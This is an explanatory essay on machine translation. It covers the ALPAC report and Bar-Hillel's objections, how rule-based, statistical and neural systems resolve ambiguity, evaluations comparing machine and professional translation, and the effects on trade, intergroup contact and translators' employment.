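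ALPAC also found no shortage of translators. The cheap service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee estimated all American spending on translation at roughly $22 million a year, and the government had already spent some $20 million on machine translation and related research. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) argues that only about $12 million or $13 million of that went to American machine translation research.

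The committee's view of demand has held up less well than its view of quality. It dismissed the long queue for one free translation programme, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That was a fair objection to spending public money on unread translations, but demand did prove vast once translation became free for everyone. Realtid reports that Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, when businesses around the world would want other languages. He also thinks the committee was unfair to compare general-purpose systems, some of them prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration that used a few carefully chosen sentences.

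ALPAC recommended research in linguistics for its own sake and practical tools for human translators. It did not ask the government to stop studying language by computer. It was impressed by an experiment at the West German armed forces' translation agency, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators without the glossary needed 66% more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

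Readers took the report to mean that machine translation had failed. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had projects. According to Hutchins, substantial US funding stopped for some twenty years, and researchers became almost ashamed of their interest in the subject. He adds that people can exaggerate the report's effect. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended before it appeared, Georgetown's had received no money since 1963, and the University of Texas continued its work until 1975.

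### Three ways to choose a word

Researchers wrote translation rules by hand until the 1990s, when statistical systems took over, and Google switched to neural networks in 2016, according to Hindustan Times' *Machine translation is almost a solved problem*. The three kinds of system handle the word "pen" quite differently.

A rule-based system looks up each word in a dictionary, works out the grammar of the sentence, and rearranges the translated words to suit the other language. It chooses between a word's meanings by following rules that people have written. For example, a rule might select the writing sense of "pen" whenever a word connected with writing is nearby. Bar-Hillel pointed out that this rule works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but not for "The inkstand was in the pen". A linguist could write another rule for that case, but would then need another for the next.

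A statistical system learns from examples. Call the source sentence s and a possible translation t, and write P(t | s) for the probability of t given s. The system looks for the t that makes this largest. By Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability,

P(t | s) = P(t) × P(s | t) ÷ P(s)

The source sentence is the same for every candidate, so P(s) makes no difference to the ranking and the system can ignore it:

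best translation = the t with the largest P(t) × P(s | t)

P(t) comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the sentence t is in the target language, regardless of the source. P(s | t) comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely the source s would be if t were its translation. The split is useful because the language model can learn from any text in the target language, which is far more plentiful than translated text.

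Suppose a simple system of this kind is translating "The box was in the pen" into German and has reached "Die Kiste war im ...". The German word for a writing pen is "Stift", and the word for a playpen is "Laufstall". The language model uses only the previous two words, "war im". The probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | Language model: chance of the word after "war im" | Translation model: chance of "pen" given the German word | Product |
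|---|---|---|---|
| Stift | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Laufstall | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.000004 |

"Stift" scores five times as high as "Laufstall", so the German sentence puts John's toy box inside a writing pen. Better numbers would not solve the problem. In the translation of "The ink was in the pen", the noun again follows "... war im", so every number in the table stays the same and the system again chooses "Stift", this time correctly. If the numbers favoured "Laufstall", the system would put the ink in a playpen. Neither model takes the box or the ink into account, so the system must get one of the two sentences wrong. Real statistical systems also matched longer phrases, which helped when a similar phrase had occurred in the training text.

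A neural system calculates P(t | s) directly, one word at a time:

P(t | s) = P(t₁ | s) × P(t₂ | s, t₁) × P(t₃ | s, t₁, t₂) × ...

Here t₁ is the first word of the translation, t₂ the second, and so on. Each factor depends on the whole source, which can include the earlier sentences about John, and on all the translated words so far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Die Kiste war im" has a probability of 0.5, and that the network then gives "Laufstall" 0.90 and "Stift" 0.03. The complete sentences have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, so the playpen version is thirty times as probable. If the source mentions ink instead of a box, the network can give "Stift" 0.90 and "Laufstall" 0.03.

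Nobody enters those numbers or writes a rule about the size of playpens. During training, the network calculates a probability for each possible next word in a human translation. The training program then adjusts millions or billions of internal values to make the translator's actual choice slightly more probable. Over many sentences, what people write about boxes, toys and ink affects those values. Modern language models also learn in much the same way from general text. According to an article from the University of Edinburgh, the first language model as large as today's was a component of Google Translate, published in 2007.

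### Which premises survived

The premise that translation needs knowledge of the world has held up well. Early neural systems were fluent but still bad at applying such knowledge. *The Box is in the Pen* (Jie He and three co-authors, 2020) tested them on Chinese sentences whose ambiguities only common sense can resolve. The systems preferred the correct English translation to an incorrect one at most 60.1% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They got both of two related sentences right in only 31% of cases. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, confirmed that adding knowledge from prior training on general text improves such results.

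The premise that nobody can give a machine this knowledge was false. Today's language models have no trouble with John and his toy box. That passage is now a poor test, since the training data must include many discussions of it, but the models show the same ability on texts that nobody wrote as puzzles. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on a brochure about "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. Google Translate had once produced the Spanish for "asthma of the hip". When Livingstone gave ChatGPT only the phrase, it kept HIP as a name.

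Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia. A network can learn the relevant regularities from text, and like a person in a room with eight chairs, it does not need a separate entry for every fact it can work out. Weaver was therefore closer to the truth about what a machine could do with context, although the words around "pen" are enough only because the machine has already learned from billions of other words. Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this when he wrote in the same survey that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". That possibility undermines his claim about every imaginable program, but he did not pursue it.

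Bar-Hillel's warning about fluent mistakes has held up much better than his impossibility argument. Some groups in 1960 wanted their programs to choose the most frequent translation when the programs could not resolve an ambiguity. Bar-Hillel objected that this would hide low quality in a "misleading and soothing disguise", because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong. He preferred visibly rough output that left the choice to an editor. The medical translator Carol Bereuter now describes the same danger. Realtid reports that she found an AI translation that had changed the Greek letter μ, for "micro", to "milli", making a dose a thousand times too high. She says such errors are much harder to spot now that the text around them sounds natural.

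### Does a translator have to understand?

The oldest remaining objection is that these systems do not understand what they translate. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project after Bar-Hillel, wrote in 1964 that the work had come up against a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only when they understood the text. ALPAC quoted him with approval.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made the best-known modern version of the argument in *The Atlantic* in January 2018. He tested Google Translate soon after it moved to neural networks. One of his English sentences described a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which lost the distinction between his and hers. A translator who had pictured the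 couple would have added words to show whose car was whose. Hofstadter described another translation, from German, as "English words haphazardly triggered by the German words" (quoted in Teach You Backwards, *Conclusions*).

One can read this as a claim about minds or as a prediction about translations. The claim about minds has no bearing on whether fully automatic high-quality translation is possible, because Bar-Hillel defined such translation by the quality of the product. A client who needs a contract translated is affected by a system's lack of understanding only if it leads to errors. Hofstadter predicted that it would, but the evidence for his prediction has weakened. Translation systems have stopped making many of the errors he collected, though there is no agreement that they understand what they translate.

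Hofstadter has changed his mind about how far such systems can go. In a 2023 interview, after the release of GPT-4, he said their progress had shaken some of his core beliefs and that he now expected machines to overtake human intelligence before long. This was a judgement about AI in general rather than a new study of translation, but he had strong reasons to resist it.

A program might still translate some texts better if it understood their purpose. Livingstone also tried ChatGPT on a public notice that asked Americans to picture water pollution as rubber duckies, and ChatGPT gave a correct, literal Spanish translation. Years earlier, her Mexican colleague had found the literal phrase bizarre as the centre of an advertisement, since the toy is not an icon in Mexico as it is in the United States, and they had written "toys" instead. Unlike the ambiguity of "pen", which has one right answer,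 this choice depends on who will read the notice and what its author hopes they will do.

### Can a system built on likelihood be reliable?

François Yvon, who studies machine translation at the French national research centre CNRS, raised a different objection in 2026. Realtid reports that he doubts the technology can become wholly reliable while it works with probabilities, because what is probably right is not always right. The difference matters in unusual cases. Realtid gives the example of a French legal document that named a woman as "Madame X, épouse Y", meaning Mrs X, wife of Y. "Épouse" can also be a verb, and the AI wrote that she was marrying Y. Bar-Hillel had worried about specialised dictionaries for the same reason. If a Russian word nearly always has one meaning in chemistry papers, nobody will notice the paper in which it has another.

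If "wholly reliable" means never wrong, Yvon is almost certainly correct. Suppose a system translates 99.9% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent of each other. Its chance of translating a 1,000-sentence contract without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. But the same arithmetic applies to a human translator with the same error rate, and people have never been wholly reliable either. Using probabilities doesn't prevent a system from being right as often as a professional, which is all that Bar-Hillel's definition requires.

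According to Taralej, Yvon's remedy is a system in which he expects one model to draft a translation, a second to look for errors and a third to improve the draft. Some companies already work roughly like this. Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) lists Booking.com among those that use AI to verify AI translation.

Experiments give the idea limited support. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) tested 12 models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Letting general-purpose models reason for longer hardly improved their first translations, and forcing them to continue after they were ready to stop made most scores worse. Reasoning helped more when models revised their own drafts. Medium-sized models reliably improved their drafts when they used reasoning, but often left them no better or made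 them worse when they didn't. The largest model in the revision tests improved its drafts without extra reasoning and gained nothing further from it. These models were small by 2026 standards, and the scores came from automatic measures and another AI model, which may miss some of the same errors.

A translation also lacks the kind of test that made the Bun rewrite possible. A program can check that every number and unit in a leaflet matches the original, which would catch the thousandfold overdose, but no such check exists for whether Mrs X is already married. The second model has to interpret that sentence and may repeat the first model's mistake.

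For this reason, Yvon thinks the real breakthrough will come when systems can flag translations that are uncertain. They could use the probabilities to do this. In the invented example, 0.90 for the playpen and 0.03 for the writing pen give no cause for concern. For "The pen was empty", with no story around it, the two numbers might be nearly equal, and the system could refer the choice to a person. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the choices are right. A wrong choice with a high probability would still get through.

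A system that sends its doubtful sentences to a person is no longer fully automatic. It is close to the partnership that Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960, in which the machine would show an editor the possible translations and never choose between them on frequency alone. He expected the editor to have to settle five or six words in an average Russian sentence. A good modern system might leave the editor a few words to settle in a whole document, if it flags the right ones.

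## How machine translations compare with those of professionals

Bar-Hillel's standard for high quality was the average qualified translator. Researchers now claim human parity when they think a system has met that standard, but the claim applies only to the test and judges they used. A system that matches professionals on Czech news may fall well short of them on Icelandic news, and one that matches them when judges see one sentence at a time may lose when the same judges read the whole article. The result also depends on which professionals the researchers hire, since some are careless. Parity usually means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, so a small test with inconsistent judges makes parity easier to claim.

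### Three ways to score a translation

Suppose a German drug leaflet contains the sentence "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen ein." A professional translates it as "Do not take the tablets before meals." System A produces "Do take the tablets before meals," and system B "Never take these pills before eating."

The oldest measure still in wide use, BLEU, is a formula for how much of the machine's wording also occurs in the professional's translation, called the reference. It counts matching single words and matching runs of two, three and four words. All six of A's words are in the reference, as are four of its five two-word runs, three of its four three-word runs and two of its three four-word runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, then lowers it if the translation is shorter than the reference, as A is by one word:

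BLEU for A = (6/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) × e^(1 − 7/6) ≈ 0.795 × 0.846 ≈ 0.67

B shares only the words "take" and "before" with the reference, and no sequence of two or more words, so it scores zero. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of some of these accidents. But the formula gives "not" no more weight than "the", so A scores higher than B even though A's sentence could harm a patient.

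Human judges can assess translations better. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional marks each error, names its type and rates it minor or major. A formula then adds up the penalties, commonly 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), the judge marks the faulty words as minor or major errors without naming a type, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this score to be steadier than one given without marking errors, because the judge has just looked closely at them.

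| | BLEU (out of 100) | MQM (0 is best) | ESA (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Do take the tablets before meals" | 67 | −5 | 15 |
| B: "Never take these pills before eating" | 0 | −1 | 90 |

The BLEU scores are calculated from the words. The other scores are invented, but most judges would agree on the order. They are for a judge who marks A's missing "not" as a major error and thinks "pills" is slightly too casual for a leaflet.

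### The 2018 dispute

In slides he prepared in 2024, Horvitz dated human parity in translation to 2018. In March of that year, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They had bilingual crowd workers score translations of Chinese news one sentence at a time, and found no significant difference between their best system's translations and those of professionals. They limited their claim to that test.

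Two groups re-tested the system within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and the human one. When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference for isolated sentences but preferred the human version for whole articles. They found the human version more fluent in both settings. Some errors don't show in a single sentence, such as when a system translates the name of a phone service one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third, though each sentence may look fine.

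Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated Chinese tends to be simpler than original Chinese and to keep some of the English structure, which makes it easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were still better than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

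Microsoft's result may well have been right for the test it used, but the test was too easy. The dispute changed how researchers test machine translation more than it settled how good the machines were. The largest yearly evaluation now uses only texts first written in the source language, and its judges see each passage in the context of its document.

### The yearly evaluation

The Conference on Machine Translation, still called WMT from its years as a workshop, compares machine translations with those of professionals every year. The organisers collect recent texts, have professional agencies translate them, and ask bilingual judges to score the human and machine translations. They then group the entries so that differences between groups are unlikely to be due to chance.

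*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. For at least one of the other four pairs, the translators were probably at fault. The Hindi translations scored poorly in an automatic quality check, and although the agency that supplied them insisted they were flawless, the judges later put them in the third group.

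The human versions did worse in a second evaluation of the 2024 translations, which used MQM. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report that no human version came first in any of the three language pairs. The human version for English to Spanish came eighth of 15, and the two for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Under ESA, all three had been in the top group. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since a top group can hold several entries with nearly equal scores. But someone who wanted to claim or deny parity could have chosen the method that supported their view. Across the MQM evaluations of 2022 to 2024, judges marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair.

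For 2025 the organisers made the texts harder. They used a program to predict which news articles, social media threads and speech clips systems would translate worst, and kept those. They then asked the judges to score only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. The evaluation covered 60 systems, though the judges scored only about 20 in each language pair. The texts were harder for people too, and the human translations reached the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it for 14 of 16 pairs, and matched or beat the human translation in 10.

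| Average ESA score, 2025 | Professional | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The Russian gap is probably due in part to weak human translations, because two AI models that checked the human work for 13 of the 15 language pairs also gave the Russian translations the lowest marks. Different sponsors paid different agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that the translations may not have been revised as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The machines were therefore compared with ordinary commercial work.

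The judges are also a weak point. In each language pair, every judge scored one common set of passages, which let the organisers measure agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation between judges was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. A researcher who rechecked some of the Serbian results found that the judges had missed words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as wrong. When the researcher rescored 40 documents, Gemini still clearly beat the human translation, but the human translation rose from sixth place to about level with the next two systems.

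The researcher also marked unusually idiomatic passages. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's, although one might expect people to excel at idiom. A system ranked near the middle had the most, nearly 6%, but it also made many grammatical errors.

### A program and human judges disagree

WMT (2026) announced tests in 23 language pairs for 2026. Systems had to follow instructions as well as translate, for example by keeping to a glossary or a formal tone. The organisers also encouraged professional translators to edit a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch, and planned no human translations for many pairs.

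*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports an unofficial ranking that one of the competing teams calculated from the judges' released scores. Human translations made from scratch came first, and post-edited translations came second or eighth, depending on how the scores are averaged. The gap between those two ranks comes mostly from speech. Judges scored each spoken clip as one passage, while a software document could contain dozens. Speech therefore made up about a fifth of the passages in the team's own entry but two thirds of the documents, so averaging by document favours those who translate speech well.

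Human translation's first place is weaker evidence of its superiority than it looks. Human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs the team studied, and judges scored different entries on different passages. The team's own entry, a selection of the best machine translations it could find, allows a rough comparison between professionals and leading systems. It scored 5.7 points below from-scratch human translation on the passages where judges had scored both, and 5.9 points below the average of six leading systems on the passages where judges had scored those systems. If the two sets of passages were similarly difficult, professionals and the leading systems performed about equally well. Teams had to submit by 2 July, so the results don't include models released since then.

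A program that scored the same year's translations ranked them very differently. Kim, Park and Kim's *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a small OpenAI model to check for errors in three passes, first for accuracy against the source, then for fluency, and then for consistency of names and terms throughout a document. Post-edited human translations came first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table and behind eleven machine systems.

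A program produced this ranking before the human scores were available. Its designers offered two explanations for why post-edited text ranked above from-scratch translation. Post-edited text may be more polished, or the program may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as an edited machine draft does, and count a translator's freer choices as errors. The human judges ranked from-scratch translation first, which makes the second explanation more likely.

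Other scoring programs have similar trouble ranking the best systems. Kanojia and colleagues tested three of them on the 2025 judgements, and they picked the translation people preferred only 56% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In 2025 the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did noticeably worse with human judges. Its makers had trained it with scoring programs much like those that produced the ranking. Automatic scores can still separate a good system from a bad one, but they're poor evidence that a system translates as well as a professional.

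### Speech

The spoken clips show the clearest human advantage in the 2026 scores. From-scratch human translations averaged 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. The passages and languages differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Gemini's score fell far more on documents with video or screenshots than the human score did on speech. Part of the reason is that judges compared each translation with the video, while the systems received speech-recognition transcripts that contained errors, though they were allowed to use the video too.

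Live interpretation is harder still, because it leaves no time to wait or correct. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. They interpreted a prepared speech on AI by the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, scored transcripts with the names removed.

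The best system conveyed the meaning of the prepared speech about as well as the better human interpreters, but no system came close to them on the interview. The interpreters often left things out, but they chose what to omit and preserved the speaker's argument. Even the best systems were more likely to distort the meaning or lose track of what the speaker was referring to. The systems also reproduced the speaker's false starts and sometimes produced nonsense.

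This rests on two recordings. The interview was also faster, at about 170 words a minute against 140, so its lack of a script may not be the only cause. Ding did not score delay or voice, and a system that conveys the meaning too late may be of little use in a conversation. The systems date from February 2026 and did not include Google's or OpenAI's speech services. The interpreters were also at a disadvantage, because they learned the topic only when they arrived, whereas professionals normally prepare.

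Simple error counts are misleading here. Ding cites a comparison of English speeches translated into Greek, in which the human interpreter made 49 errors and the AI made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were close, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI. The AI also had the easier task of translating a written transcript. An earlier claim, from 2024, that AI matched human interpreters from English into Chinese was based on a threshold taken from the literature, and no interpreter worked on the same speeches.

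### Literature, law and medicine

In the 2025 results, the best systems scored 98 out of 100 on fiction translated into Japanese, Chinese and Serbian, higher than on news or social media. These scores do not establish that machines match professionals at translating literature, because nobody compared the translations with the work of an established literary translator. The English fiction was also just two chapters of one amateur story from the website Archive of Our Own, and the organisers had too few stories to pick out difficult ones. The judges were looking for errors, and a translation can be free of errors and still flatten the author's voice. Kocmi and colleagues say that this may explain the high scores.

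The yearly evaluation also doesn't show how machines compare with professionals on contracts or medical documents, because the organisers deliberately choose subjects that judges can assess without specialist training. Technical terms are likely to cause trouble in such documents. In 2025 researchers who set the systems special tests found that the best ones still struggled with the vocabulary of particular fields. WMT ran a separate contest on terminology in 2026, and the conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists its findings under the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". This suggests that a law firm can avoid many of these errors if it has a good glossary.

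Machine translations can also get names wrong, and automatic checks are bad at catching these errors. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in human reference translations with others of the same kind, such as one painter's for another's, none of the scoring programs reliably detected the changes. In the three language pairs where judges recorded name errors separately, they also made up between 3% and 15% of all errors in the human translations.

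For a court or a hospital, the average score matters less than the number of very bad passages. In 2026 about 15% of the passages in the entry by Kanojia and colleagues scored below 50, against about 11% for post-edited human translations. Neither figure would be acceptable in a drug leaflet. A serious publisher would have a second person check any translation, human or machine. A fair test of parity would compare the machine with the result of that whole process, but the yearly evaluation does not do this.

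### Languages with little text

Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, has very little written text for a system to learn from. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8 out of 100 for translation into Maasai, and the human translation scored 9.6, a statistically significant difference. By the usual definition this is parity or better, but the organisers called the quality of translation into Maasai largely unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, which many Maasai speak but is from a different language family. The judges agreed with each other less than in any other language pair where the organisers measured agreement, so the fault may lie with the translators, the judges or both.

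A shortage of text does not always have this effect. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, also has little training text, but Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6. Icelandic has few speakers but a long written tradition, and professional translators led by ten points, the widest human lead of the year.

Programs meant to detect bad translations can also miss output in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues used scoring programs to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. Of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. These translations scored highly because they were fluent and kept the meaning. Adding a simple language check solved the problem. There were no human translations into Kazakh or Belarusian for comparison, so these results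 cannot show whether the systems have reached parity in either language.

### What an editor changes

One can also judge a machine's draft by how much a translator has to change before publishing it. In the Open Knowledge Association's Wikipedia study, translators changed 27% of the text, and most of the changes corrected errors that the AI had introduced.

The study had no human drafts for comparison, so the 27% does not show how far machine translations are from matching those of professionals. Editors also change the work of human translators, partly to correct it and partly because they prefer different wording. A fairer study would give editors a mix of human and machine drafts without saying which was which, and count the changes to each.

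Editing a machine translation does not guarantee a better result than the best system's output. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged the 2026 scores by passage, six systems ranked above the post-edited human translations. An editor who starts from a weaker system's draft may correct every error but keep clumsy phrasing that a better system would have avoided.

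## What machine translation has changed for translators and between peoples

Horvitz forecast that translation systems would catalyse "unprecedented understanding and cooperation between people". Good translations are only a means to that, since two people can understand every word the other says and still refuse to cooperate. He gave no reasons for his forecast, but it needs an argument something like this:

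1. Cheap translation removes a barrier between people who speak different languages.
2. With the barrier gone, those people have more contact with each other.
3. More contact leads to more understanding and cooperation.

The evidence gets weaker with each step.

### How much people translate

Translation has become cheap. The trillion words a month mentioned earlier include text that people translate with Google's search engine and phone camera tools (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). More than a billion people use Google for translation each month, so each person translates at most about 1,000 words on average, or two pages.

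A professional who translates 2,500 words a day, 20 days a month, produces 50,000 words a month. It would take about 20 million such people to match Google's volume. Without machine translation, nearly all of this text would have gone untranslated, because nobody would have paid people to translate it.

These are the company's own figures for words translated, not conversations, so a tourist reading a menu and a pupil copying homework both add to the total. The phrase people translate most often is "Thank you". Over a third of live speech sessions last more than five minutes, which sounds more like real conversation, but Google does not give the number of sessions. All the common language pairs that Yao lists include English, so the service may do less for a Turk who wants to talk to an Indonesian. Google also counts 95% of the world's population as covered, but a supported language can still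 get translations as poor as those into Maasai.

### Trade on eBay

The best evidence that cheaper translation brings people into contact comes from shopping. In 2014 eBay introduced a new machine translation system for buyers in Latin America. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, measured what happened to sales by American sellers. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

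effect = change in exports to countries that got the new system − change in exports to countries that did not

The new machine translation system raised exports by an estimated 10.9% over what they would have been without it. According to SciTechDaily, Brynjolfsson said this was equivalent, for the goods in the study, to making the world 26% smaller.

Translation is probably the cause, because gains were larger for less experienced buyers and for goods that differ from one seller to the next, where the buyer has to read the description. The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version, *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018), estimated it at 17.5%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. It also depends on the assumption that trade with Latin America would otherwise have changed as trade with the other countries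 did.

Some economists doubted that the result would carry over to trade in general. When Richard Baldwin suggested in 2018 that machine learning was tearing down language barriers, a reply on VoxEU accepted that the eBay study was careful but advised readers, "Don't hold your breath". Someone buying a used camera needs to understand one page, while a company choosing a foreign supplier has to negotiate a contract, trust the other side and deal with its courts. Translation removes only part of that difficulty. Frey, an economist at Oxford, is more hopeful about services and thinks small firms in Nairobi or Dhaka could now bid for projects abroad, though the eBay data cannot confirm his forecast.

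### From contact to understanding

An eBay sale also involves very little contact between the buyer and seller, who may never exchange a message. The study measured sales rather than what buyers and sellers thought of each other.

In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was modest, at about −0.21, and may partly reflect tolerant people seeking out contact. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues later reviewed the 27 studies they found that assigned contact at random and measured the result at least a day afterwards. Contact usually reduced prejudice in these too, but noticeably less when the prejudice was ethnic or racial, which is the kind that matters most for relations between peoples. Much of this research concerns people who meet in person,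 often to work on something together, and reading a stranger's translated post may not have the same effect.

Even a shared language, which is better than any translation system, doesn't always prevent mass violence. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda spoke the same language before the genocide of 1994, and the two sides in the American Civil War also shared a language. Horvitz expected only a catalyst, so these cases don't refute him, but they suggest that language is often not the main obstacle to cooperation.

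Machine translation can also lead to contact that people would rather have avoided. Haaretz reported that in October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours. Without the software, they might never have noticed the post. A correct translation would have prevented this arrest, but accurate software also helps a government read the messages of people it distrusts.

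Translation errors can also damage cooperation in less dramatic ways. The Open Knowledge Association, whose articles are AI-assisted, has added over 10,000 translated articles to Wikipedia. Realtid reports that Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's paid translators in 2026 after finding invented material, including false references. The association's founder says that well under 1% of the articles were flagged. Even so, volunteers had to spend time checking translations that were meant to help people share knowledge across languages.

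There is good evidence that machine translation increases some kinds of contact, and moderate evidence that some kinds of contact reduce prejudice, but these may not be the same kinds. A claim of "unprecedented" cooperation would need much stronger evidence.

### Fewer jobs for people with languages

People who learn each other's languages usually get to know each other in the process. If they decide not to learn because machines can translate for them, they could lose this source of understanding while gaining another.

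Llanos-Paredes and Frey looked for this effect, and for an effect on translators' jobs, in 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Where people used it more, employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German fell. According to Frey, demand fell less in IT and engineering. But job adverts don't show how many people learn a language, or why. Teenagers seldom choose Spanish because of a job advert. The OECD also finds that English is the language schools teach most in most countries, and American adverts don't measure demand for English. By Google's count, about a third of people who use Google Translate on a phone do so partly to learn or practise a language, so the tool may discourage some learners and help others.

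Translators' employment also suffered where people used Google Translate more. A city could lose translators for other reasons, such as a fall in immigration, so the economists used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much people use Google Translate but should affect translators' jobs in no other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Frey puts the loss at about 28,000 jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023.

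That is a lot for an occupation of fewer than 80,000 people. But the method compares places, and translators can work for clients anywhere. If a company in Chicago stops hiring a translator who lives in Maine, the job disappears from a place where people may hardly use Google Translate. The national total is therefore less reliable than the direction of the effect.

### Has the occupation been automated?

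Software now translates far more words than people do, usually with nobody correcting the output. But translation has not been automated as an occupation, because employers still need people to do it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts tens of thousands of jobs for interpreters and translators. The figures below come from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* and from two reports by the trade publication Slator on earlier official estimates, for 2016 and 2023.

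| Year | Interpreters and translators in the US |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 |
| 2023 | 78,300 |
| 2025 | 73,900 |
| 2026, as the Bureau forecast from 2016 | 80,300 |
| 2035, as the Bureau now forecasts | 75,400 |

The Bureau had forecast that the occupation would grow by 18% in ten years. After nine years it had grown by about 8%, and it had shrunk since 2023. The Bureau revises its methods, so small differences between years may mean little, but the forecast was clearly too high. The Bureau now forecasts growth of only 2% over the next decade.

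The total could hide a much worse decline among translators, because it includes interpreters. The Bureau expects video calls to create more work for sign language interpreters, for example. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20% from its peak, mostly in the last five years, and that their wages have fallen relative to other people's. Staff translators and interpreters still earned a median of $60,170 in 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations. But the Bureau's pay figure leaves out the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs and have less protection against lower rates.

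Freelancers' losses are easier to trace to the technology. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* examined one of the world's largest freelancing platforms around the time Google switched to neural translation, and found a considerable drop in translation jobs for languages that the new system covered. Standard jobs were affected more than creative ones. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had a similar effect. Freelance translators then completed fewer tasks and earned less on average, according to work by Qiao and colleagues described in the research review *AI and jobs* (2025). These platforms react unusually fast because clients can stop hiring at any moment. A hospital or a ministry may take years to follow.

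Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026) reports that Peng Tianyang, the dean of a Beijing translation school, cited an industry report in June 2026 on translation in China. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the number of people working in translation rose 0.9%, to about 6.9 million. Peng warned against too much pessimism, because the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. That may reassure the industry, but it offers translators little reassurance if the missing revenue comes from work that no translator did.

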